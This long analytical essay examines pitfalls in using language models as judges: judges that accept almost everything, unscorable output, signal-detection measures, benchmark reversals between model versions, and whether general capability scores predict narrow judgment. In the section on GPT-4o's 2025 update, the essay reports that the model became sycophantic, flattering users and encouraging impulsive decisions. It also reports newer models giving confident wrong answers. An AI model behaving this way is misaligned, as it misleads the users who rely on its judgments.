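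Related items add noise that the simple formula misses. If a judge misunderstands a search query, it may misgrade every passage for that query, so 200 such passages provide much less information than 200 unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each text. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found typical published standard errors to be 40% to 60% too small.

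### Judges that always say yes

Some small models give nearly every item the same verdict. In one informal test, ten open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters judged 600 chatbot responses, answering 1 if a response was competent and complete and 0 if it wasn't. A human checker gave a 1 to 57% of the responses. Six of the models gave a 1 to more than 95% of them, and one of those six gave a 1 to 98%. That model agreed with the human on 56.8% of the responses, slightly less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering 1.

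Such a score depends almost entirely on the share of good responses in the dataset. If only 30% of the responses had been good, the same judge would have scored about 30%. It could therefore beat a larger and more discerning judge on one dataset and lose badly to it on another.

*JUDGEBOARD* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias toward accepting answers on problems with checkable solutions. The judges had to decide whether another model's solutions to mathematics problems were right, and about half were wrong. On algebra, Llama 3.1 8B was correct 52.1% of the time but caught only 5.4% of the wrong solutions. The smallest Qwen3 model caught 2.2%. An evaluator can detect such judges by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong solutions and averaging the two figures. A judge that accepts everything then scores 50%, whatever share of the solutions is right.

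### Output that can't be scored

Some judges give no usable verdict at all. In the informal test, Llama 3 8B failed to judge 37.5% of the responses and Llama 3.1 8B failed on 45.3%. How the evaluator counts these failures determines whether the newer release looks better:

| Model | Correct, out of all responses | Correct, out of those it judged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | 66.2% |

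The update appears to make no difference in the first column but to bring an 8-point improvement in the second. Both results are valid, and the first matters more to a user who needs a verdict on every item. Someone interested in the model's judgment might prefer the second, although Llama 3.1 may have failed on the harder responses, which would skew the comparison.

Researchers handle failures differently. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models can review formal mathematics, counts failures against accuracy but excludes them from precision and recall. Its simplest prompt also requires a reply of exactly one word, so a correct verdict inside a sentence counts as a failure. The scoring program for *SLMJury* (2026) looks for a verdict in six different ways and, as a last resort, takes the final mention of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the reply. A wordy small model could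 do well under *SLMJury*'s scoring and fail under *LeanReviewBench*'s.

Failures are often most common in the smallest models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a program could not extract an answer from models' replies to six multiple-choice tests. For EuroLLM, the failure rate was 66% to 99% with 1.7 billion parameters and at most 12% with 9 billion. But a larger model can also fail more often than a smaller one. On one difficult science test, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model failed on 21.2% of the questions and the 8-billion one on 4.9%. If the evaluator counts failures as wrong answers, that difference alone could make the larger model score lower than the smaller one.

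In Ozaki's study, models found no violations in 12 of the 62 test conditions. In three of these, the model ran out of space while still reasoning. In two it ran out of time, in five no findings could be recovered from its output, and in two it stopped after about a hundred tokens. One 14 GB model repeated a single finding 358 times and scored 4 out of 40. It scored 19 when Ozaki gave it a checklist, so an evaluator who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

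Failures of this kind may also explain a large gap between two models in *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026), which tested small models as agents. The models had to call software tools over several steps to find the cause of an unexpected cloud-computing bill or a technical fault. Phi 3.5 scored close to 0%, while Phi 4 Mini, a newer model of the same size, scored 28.6%. Across the Phi family, more than half of the failures involved a tool error or too many steps. In the Qwen family, about 90% were wrong answers from models that had completed the process. The breakdown doesn't report Phi 3.5 separately, but its near-zero score probably reflects difficulty operating the tools more than poor diagnosis.

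### Floors and ceilings

A test that is far too hard or far too easy can't separate good judges from bad ones. The agent benchmark has 35 tasks about technical faults, and the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families averaged 5.9%, 1.3% and 2.2% on them. That is about two tasks for a typical Qwen model and less than one for the others. When scores this low don't change with model size, it means only that the tasks were too hard for all the models.

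Ozaki's figure-checking task is too easy to separate the best models. It contains five defects, and four of the 12 models found all of them. These four took up between 17 and 38 GB, while the five largest models found three or four defects. The medium-sized models averaged 0.8 more defects than the largest, but a difference that big would arise by chance about 12% of the time. A model with a perfect score might also have found many more defects than its rivals in a harder set.

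Guessing gets about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, and the smallest models scored near that level on hindsight neglect. If two judges score 51% and 54%, both are close to guessing, so which one scored higher means little.

### Reversals that noise can't explain

Sampling noise is a more plausible explanation for small gaps on small samples, but some reversals, in which a newer model scores lower, are too large for it to explain. In the relevance grading by Yu and colleagues, exact match under EXAM fell by 33 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, while repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models varied by less than 0.1 points. With 9,260 passages, the standard error of that drop would be only about 2 points even if it were three times the simple estimate, so sampling noise did not cause the drop. Failed outputs are harder to rule out, since early Llama models often gave invalid scores with the same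 prompt.

Ozaki's data also contain one clear case of a smaller model finding more violations than a larger one from another family. Of 40 violations, the 17 GB Qwen3.8 model found 33 and the 65 GB gpt-oss model found 16. An exact paired test gives a p-value below 0.004 regardless of how many violations both models found. The test assumes that the violations are independent, which they may not be because they all come from one manuscript, but a gap of 17 is still unlikely to be due to chance.

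The judges of mathematics solutions provide a reversal within one family. Qwen3-8B did worse than Qwen3-4B in all three branches of mathematics that Bi and colleagues report:

| Branch | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 64.2% | 57.4% |
| Number theory | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| Counting and probability | 74.4% | 66.7% |

The published percentages imply about 500 solutions in total, of which the smaller model judged 70% correctly and the larger one 62%. Even if the two had judged separate samples, a gap this large would have a p-value of about 0.006. Some caution is reasonable because this is one of many comparisons in the study, but all three branches agree, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The whole gap comes from the wrong solutions, where the smaller model caught about 43% and the larger one 24%. The larger model did slightly better on the right solutions, accepting about 98%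 of them against 96%.

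## Lost ability or changed behaviour

Qwen3-8B missed more of the wrong mathematics solutions than the smaller Qwen3-4B. It may be worse at spotting mistakes, or it may spot them about as well but need more evidence before it rejects a solution. A new prompt or cut-off might correct the second problem, but neither can supply an ability the model lacks. Researchers argued over the same two explanations in 2023, when GPT-4 seemed to have lost the ability to recognise prime numbers.

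### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of their paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

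But all 500 numbers were prime, so a change in the model's default answer could have caused the whole drop, as in the task about John's pet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They gave the models 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime). The March GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the default answer had changed.

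Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the revised paper reports a fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The old and new figures fit together if the results on primes stayed the same:

| GPT-4 version | Primes right | Composites right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version scored about 50% because it almost always answered "composite" and half the numbers were composite. The March version got some of the composites right, so it was not answering "prime" every time. The revised test therefore shows a real drop in accuracy.

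The two teams disagreed about the March version partly because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor and 67% are even or end in 5. A model that answered "composite" only when a number was even or ended in 5 would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March GPT-4. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but its written reasoning was unreliable on less obvious cases. In one answer it said that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

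Most of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 answered. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When Chen and colleagues left out that request, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%.

A second task gives clearer evidence because it has no yes-or-no default. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The published differences imply that its accuracy without that prompt rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it no longer worked through the problem when asked.

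GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the correct answer, but only the first answer counted. In June it reasoned first, and its accuracy on the prime test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model gets its capabilities in pre-training, while later fine-tuning mostly changes which ones it displays. That was a reasonable rule in 2023, but it is weaker now that developers use post-training to teach models to reason, because an update can change a model's abilities as well as its behaviour.

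### Separating skill from threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, gives a way to measure the two separately. It needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of faulty items that a judge flags, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of sound items that it flags. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

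c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, −1 for 16% and 2 for 98%. The first result, d′, measures how well the judge tells faulty items from sound ones, and is zero when the judge flags both equally often. The second, c, is the decision threshold, and a positive value means the judge leans towards not flagging items.

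Suppose an update changes a judge as follows:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy if 10% of items are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| After | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 55% |

The judge can tell the items apart as well as before, but its accuracy falls by 29 points because it flags them much more readily.

The same calculation for the Qwen3 models gives a d′ of about 1.6 for the smaller model (hit rate about 43%, false-alarm rate about 4%) and 1.4 for the larger one (about 24% and 2%). With around 500 solutions, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference in c, from 1.0 to 1.4, is unlikely to be. The larger model was more reluctant to call a solution wrong, but the data don't show that it was worse at recognising wrong solutions.

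Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, whether using a tool was wise in a given situation. A humidifier, for instance, helps a very dry room but not a dangerously wet one. Within most families, larger models were better at telling wise uses from unwise ones, but across all the models, the threshold for calling a use wise showed no relation to size.

Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds that were wrong in opposite directions. The older one approved too few actions, and the newer one, version 3.2, approved too many. Version 3.2 also gave 93% of research proposals the same score in Zhang and Yang's study.

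Dong and colleagues also shifted the threshold deliberately by altering a model's internal activity to make it readier to act, then training the original model to imitate the altered copy. In four models, this moved the threshold without a significant change in skill. Accuracy rose where the model had been too cautious and fell where it had been too permissive. The same training change can therefore look like progress on one benchmark and decline on another.

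A model can also appear to apply a strict threshold because it prefers a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, and found that three Qwen3.5 models had seemed cautious mainly because they tended to answer "No". An evaluator could check the prime-number result the same way, by asking whether each number is composite.

A small difference in d′ is weak evidence of a change in skill. The formula assumes that the evidence for faulty items and for sound items is equally spread out, and when the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone can change the calculated d′. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of three models answering factual questions, found unequal spreads.

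Measures of agreement pose a similar problem because weighted kappa also falls when a judge becomes too harsh. Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change how harshly models graded essays but not their agreement with human scores. The prediction failed, although the correlations barely changed.

### Finding faults in engineering requirements

A requirement states what a system must do, and a badly written one can cause expensive redesign later. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to find faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Each model checked every requirement against nine categories, giving 117 yes-or-no verdicts, and repeated the task 100 times. Three of the researchers had agreed on the correct verdicts. The table gives median rates for six of the models and the d′ calculated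 from those rates.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 15% | none |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 20% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 26% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 11% | 0.79 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, false alarms rose from 15% to 24%, but the model went from finding no faults to finding almost half of them. Whether accuracy improves depends on how common faults are. In this study, 26% of the correct verdicts were faults, and accuracy rose from 63% to 68%. If only 10% had been faults, the same rates would give

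GPT-4o: 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%

GPT-5: 0.10 × 0.47 + 0.90 × 0.76 = 73.1%

An evaluator whose requirements were mostly sound would therefore report a decline in accuracy after replacing a model that found no faults with one that found nearly half of them. At these rates, the older model is more accurate whenever fewer than about 16% of the correct verdicts are faults.

GPT-4o's 15% false-alarm rate is probably a quirk of the scoring. One of the nine categories was "No issues", and every requirement had at least one fault, so a tick in that category always counted as a false alarm. A model that ticked it for all 13 requirements would have 13 of 87 possible false alarms, or 15%. GPT-4o probably approved everything, which means it had a very high threshold. We can't calculate its d′, because z has no finite value at a hit rate of 0%. The quirk also affects the newer models' rates to some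 extent, so their d′ values are rough.

By contrast, GPT-5.5 seems to have been worse than GPT-5 at telling faults from sound writing, at least with this prompt. A stricter threshold for flagging faults would have reduced both hits and false alarms, but only the hits fell. On a second set of 20 requirements written by students, GPT-5 again had a higher hit rate than GPT-5.5, 61% against 53%.

Even so, the first set contains only 30 faults, and the two models differ by about five. If GPT-5.5 missed five faults that GPT-5 found and found none that GPT-5 missed, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06. Running each model 100 times doesn't make up for the small number of faults, because every run used the same requirements.

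### Answering instead of avoiding

A model's threshold for answering at all can also change. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting data. They classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that didn't address the question.

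Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers, but they avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. They gave plausible wrong answers to some of the questions that earlier models would have avoided. Suppose an old model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Accuracy has doubled, but the user has 15 more wrong answers to catch.

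The older models were not more aware of their limits. Much of their avoidance was output that nobody could interpret as an answer, and in most cases avoidance didn't become much more common as questions got harder. With the newer models, users lost an obvious sign of failure. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they knew to be difficult.

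Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused the change by penalising answers that hedge or look uncertain. An LLM judge may also avoid expressing uncertainty. Many grading prompts make this worse by requiring a score for every item, so the judge has to guess when the passage is cut off or the criteria don't apply.

The problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples in which OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models made similar mistakes, including answering questions beyond their ability. The examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem was, and the models are now two years old.

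One remedy is to set the threshold explicitly. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) proposes estimating a model's confidence in each answer and replacing the answer with "I don't know" when confidence is below a cutoff such as 80%. This helps only if the estimates are accurate.

### What a length limit can recover

The best evidence that an ability is hidden rather than lost would be a prompt that restores it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports such a result for the 115 benchmark problems, out of 1,485, on which small models beat large ones. With ordinary prompts, the small models led by 28.4 percentage points on average. The paper's explanation is that large models write too much and make mistakes as a result.

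The size of that lead is misleading because the study selected problems on which the small models' average score was more than 5 points higher, then used the same answers to measure the lead. This selection rule also guarantees that all 115 gaps favour small models, although the study treats that as a sign of a systematic effect.

We can estimate how much luck alone would contribute. The study's list of models includes 19 small and 4 large ones, although its text gives 10 and 11. Suppose that every model has a 60% chance of solving every problem, and that their mistakes are independent. On each problem, the gap between the two groups' average scores then has a standard deviation of

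√[0.6 × 0.4 × (1/19 + 1/4)] = 0.27

or 27 percentage points. The small models would lead by more than 5 points on about 42% of problems, and their average lead on those problems would be 25 points. Using 10 small and 11 large models instead gives an average lead of about 20 points.

Small models would beat large ones on some problems by chance, even if the large models were much better overall. If large models solved 80% of problems and small models 60%, the small models would still lead by more than 5 points on about 15% of problems, and their average lead on those problems would be 19 points. Most of the published 28.4-point gap could therefore come from how the study chose the problems. These calculations are only a guide, because real models make many of the same mistakes. A fair test would choose the problems using one group of models and measure the gap with another.

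The study also gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with a limit on the length of the answer, such as 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the small models' fell by 3.1 points from 84.4%. The effect varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, length limit |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
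| Advanced science and mathematics | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| School science | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| Common sense | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| Reading comprehension | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

The limit put the large models ahead on two benchmarks, but it left the small ones ahead on three and by 14.8 points overall.

Some of this recovery would probably have happened with any new prompt, because the study had selected problems that large models happened to get wrong, and a new set of answers should contain fewer mistakes. The study also chose large models for this experiment partly because they were especially prone to overlong answers, and it describes the result as an upper estimate for that reason. A neutral rewording with no length limit would have shown how much the limit contributed.

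The new prompts changed more than the length of the answers. On the multiple-choice tests, the ordinary prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer", while the new one asked for the letter of the chosen option and one sentence of explanation. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, and the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a choice, so some of the improvement may have come from answers that were easier to score. The experiment supports trying a shorter answer format before rejecting a large model, but it doesn't show how much ability ordinary prompts hide.

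### Training for approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this could happen unintentionally.

In this kind of training, a model writes several responses, reward signals rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

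Such a change can alter a verdict even if the model still knows the right one. Suppose a user submits an essay that deserves a 2, and training rewards each possible grade for accuracy and user approval:

| Grade given | Accuracy reward | Approval reward | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

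These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights. Training favours the accurate grade when the weight on approval is lower and the generous grade when it is higher, although the essay is equally hard to assess in both cases.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. A developer can therefore miss a change in judgment even when it checks mathematics, coding and general usefulness.

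The account describes conversations with users and includes no grading results. A model may flatter less when it marks anonymous essays than when it talks to the writer. But the case shows that a model can change without a new name. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so recording the judge only as "GPT-4o" may not identify the version used.

### When the prompt stays the same

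A user with a fixed prompt gets worse judgments whether the model has lost an ability or stopped using it. Narayanan and Kapoor, defending GPT-4 in AI as Normal Technology, wrote that hearing the capabilities still exist is "little comfort" to someone who now needs new prompts to use them. In another test from the prime-number paper, GPT-4 began adding text around its code, so the output no longer ran as a program. When Chen and colleagues removed the text, the June version's code did better than the March version's, but software that ran the output directly would still have failed.

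Finding a new prompt also takes work and may not solve the problem. A different prompt reversed the apparent decline of GPT-5 Mini in relevance grading. In peer review, Guo removed the sentence about how selective to be, replaced it with an explicit acceptance rate, and tried a much shorter system prompt, but Claude Opus 4.6 still favoured acceptance more often than Opus 5.5, by 43 to 79 percentage points. Zhang and Yang gave old and new judges the same facts about each proposal, and in another test the same list of defects, but the judges' scores still differed.

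Adjusting the scores afterwards can correct a uniform shift, but the user needs fresh human grades to know how much to adjust them. Adjustment can't help when a judge gives nearly everything the same score. A claim that a better prompt would restore a model's judgment needs testing on items that weren't used to choose the prompt. Until someone finds such a prompt for GPT-5.5, an engineer who uses the model as Shefa and colleagues did should expect it to miss about 70% of the faults in requirements like theirs.

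## Whether general capability scores predict narrow judgment

A general capability score is a single number meant to represent a model's overall ability, such as an average over benchmarks. It predicts a model's average over many tasks much better than its result on any one of them. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, reports almost no link between its results and four popular measures of ability. Someone who has no human grades to test an LLM judge against will probably still choose it by a general score, which is a reasonable start because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

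### One general factor

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means that the model that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about three times in four.

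According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, and a model scores higher if it does better on harder benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places model capabilities and benchmark difficulty on a single scale.

To check how well one number can stand for many, researchers often use principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, called the first component. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is

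share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

For 12 unrelated benchmarks, this is 1/12, or 8%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%. The actual share was 79%.

Other recent studies give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one general factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one general factor explained almost 70% of the variation.

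Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at only about half for the data behind the index. It also describes a weaker second component, on which Claude models scored highest. They were good at agentic tasks such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their general ability would suggest.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One is that a single underlying ability affects performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. The other is that models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. If there is one underlying ability, an LLM judge's grading should improve even if no developer works on it, whereas if there are many, grading improves only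 when someone works on it or on something close to it. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

### How much of the factor is time

Newer models are better at most things, and this alone makes benchmarks correlate. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the general factor (R² = 0.505).

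Zhu then removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The general factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is uncertain (the margin of error runs from −5 to +33 points), but a large general factor remained. Model size has a similar effect. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests on an older leaderboard fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns (2026) removed the trend with scale in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

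A user usually chooses between a few current models, which differ much less in general ability than all the models on a leaderboard. Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.73 with skill at some narrow task across all models, and the models on the user's shortlist vary half as much in general ability. Within the shortlist, the correlation is

0.5 × 0.73 / √(1 − 0.73² + 0.25 × 0.73²) = 0.47

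The model with the higher general score would then be better at the narrow task about 66% of the time, down from 76%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to show a decline, because even unrelated scores would often produce a 64% share with so few models.

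### Averages and single tasks

A general score can follow the average closely while saying little about each task. Suppose general ability accounts for 30% of the variation between models on each of 20 tasks, and the other 70% is specific to each task. When we average the 20 scores, the specific parts mostly cancel, and the share of the average that general ability explains is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 / 20) = 0.90

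The same general score explains 90% of the variation in the average and 30% of the variation on any one task.

Scaling research shows this difference. In 2024, Gadre and colleagues found that models' average error over a set of tasks followed their prediction loss closely enough to forecast. But taken one at a time, only 39% of that study's tasks improved predictably, as Lourie and colleagues showed. They counted a task as predictable if it closely fitted the relationship

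performance = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. Someone planning a training run may need only the average. Someone who wants to know whether the next model will grade essays better needs the result for one task, and it may be among the other 61%.

*CogBattery* (2026) found the same pattern in 54 models that took a set of cognitive tests, including tests of working memory. The first component of the test scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, so size explained about 64% of the variation in that component. But the component explained only 39% of the variation in the scores. If size affects the scores only through this component, it explains about 0.64 × 0.39, or 25%, of the variation on a typical test.

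A general score can still predict some individual tasks well. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other 11. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, the average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, while release date and scale alone predicted 46%.

This is the best evidence for choosing a model by its general score, but the 11 benchmarks always included the three other professional ones, and Zhu did not test how well the remaining eight would do without them. The battery also contains nothing like relevance grading or essay marking, so a user who relies on it for those tasks is assuming that they behave like the ones it contains. Correlations between Epoch AI's index and its individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, even though each benchmark had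 helped to determine the index.

### How MoReBench scores moral reasoning

*MoReBench* has 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some the model advises a person, and in others it must choose its own action. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 per dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each set. In one dilemma, an AI chess tutor considers giving fewer hints because its students have come to depend on it. One criterion is whether the reasoning includes the point that students who stop thinking for themselves will do worse in tournaments.

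Each criterion has a weight from +1 (slightly important) to +3 (critically important), or from −1 to −3 if it describes something the reasoning should avoid. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, decides whether the reasoning meets each one. The score is

score = 100 × (weight of the criteria satisfied) / (total weight)

where all weights count as positive, and reasoning satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. If a dilemma had criteria weighted +3, +2, +2 and −3, and the reasoning met the first two and avoided the fault, it would score 100 × (3 + 2 + 3) / 10, or 80. The formula as printed would run from −1 to 1, but the published scores only make sense as percentages of this kind.

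Longer reasoning has more chances to meet criteria, so the study also reports a corrected score, which is the original score per 1,000 characters of reasoning. GPT-5 scored 61.3 with reasoning that averaged 3,895 characters, so its corrected score is 15.7.

The researchers tested 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas. They scored the reasoning that each model produced before its answer, and separately the answer itself. Five families included more than one size:

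| Family, smallest to largest | Reasoning | Reasoning, corrected for length | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 60.9, 64.0, 61.3 | 12.2, 14.2, 15.7 | 72.3, 75.6, 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 | 57.1, 50.9 | 30.1, 40.0 | 63.4, 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 36.6, 41.4, 36.1 | 10.9, 16.5, 13.3 | 71.7, 75.0, 74.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B, 120B | 57.7, 50.8 | 24.7, 39.9 | 71.7, 69.9 |
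| Qwen3 30B, 235B | 70.3, 69.8 | 19.0, 22.1 | 75.4, 77.6 |

The largest model did not score highest on uncorrected reasoning in any family. *MoReBench* suggests that this may be inverse scaling, since small models have to write out steps that large ones can take without writing them down.

### Testing the MoReBench result

The result depends heavily on which column we use. After the length correction, the largest model led in four of the five families. On final answers, the largest model led in the Claude and Qwen families, although the paper's text says the smaller model won in both.

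Neither reasoning score is a good measure of quality. The uncorrected score rewards coverage. When experts wrote high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, their reasoning averaged 53 to 55, while the models' much longer final answers averaged 72. The corrected score favors short text too much. Negative criteria make up about 10% of the total weight, so 100 characters of empty text that avoided every fault would score about 10 before the correction and about 98 after it, while the highest corrected score of any model was 40.

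Another problem is that developers of commercial models mostly release a generated summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and a summary can leave out considerations the model took into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest of all 14 models on reasoning, at 36.1, but its final answers scored 74.3, above GPT-5's. Among the open models, whose original reasoning is available, the smaller gpt-oss model led the larger one by 7 points, and the smaller Qwen model led by half a point. Of the five apparent reversals, only the gpt-oss one is both sizeable and unaffected by the summary problem, but the smaller gpt-oss model also wrote almost twice as much as the larger one.

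*MoReBench* also compares its scores with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, and with three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, mathematics, and programming. The correlations for reasoning ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and *MoReBench* concludes that general benchmarks can't predict moral reasoning.

That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 14 models. At that size, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.37 to 0.66, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. For final answers, the correlations ran from −0.115 to 0.429, and the interval around the highest reaches 0.78, above the median correlation between ordinary benchmarks. The models were also all advanced reasoning models from around 2025, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations. The results are evidence against a very close link with the reasoning scores,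 such as the median correlation of 0.90 between Epoch AI's index and its own benchmarks, but they are consistent with either a moderate link or none.

The same study includes a test closer to ordinary grading, and its results look quite different. To choose a judge, the researchers had several models decide whether 300 answers met their criteria, 7,176 verdicts in all, and compared these with a human expert's. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over "met" and "not met", on a scale of 0 to 100.

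| Judge | Minimal reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 | 76.0 | 77.9 |

Accuracy rose with size at both settings, and the larger gpt-oss model also beat the smaller one, by 77.2 to 76.1. But general ability predicted accuracy only roughly here too. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, scored 77.4, just behind GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 2 points lower with reasoning than without it. A second human expert scored 74.9 against the first, so most of these models agreed with the first expert more often than the second expert did.

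*MoReBench* is weak evidence that moral judgment is independent of general ability. In Takemoto's study of self-driving-car dilemmas, larger models did come closer to human preferences. That study scored models on the choices they made, whereas *MoReBench* scores them on how many relevant considerations they mention.

### What a model of a given size can reach

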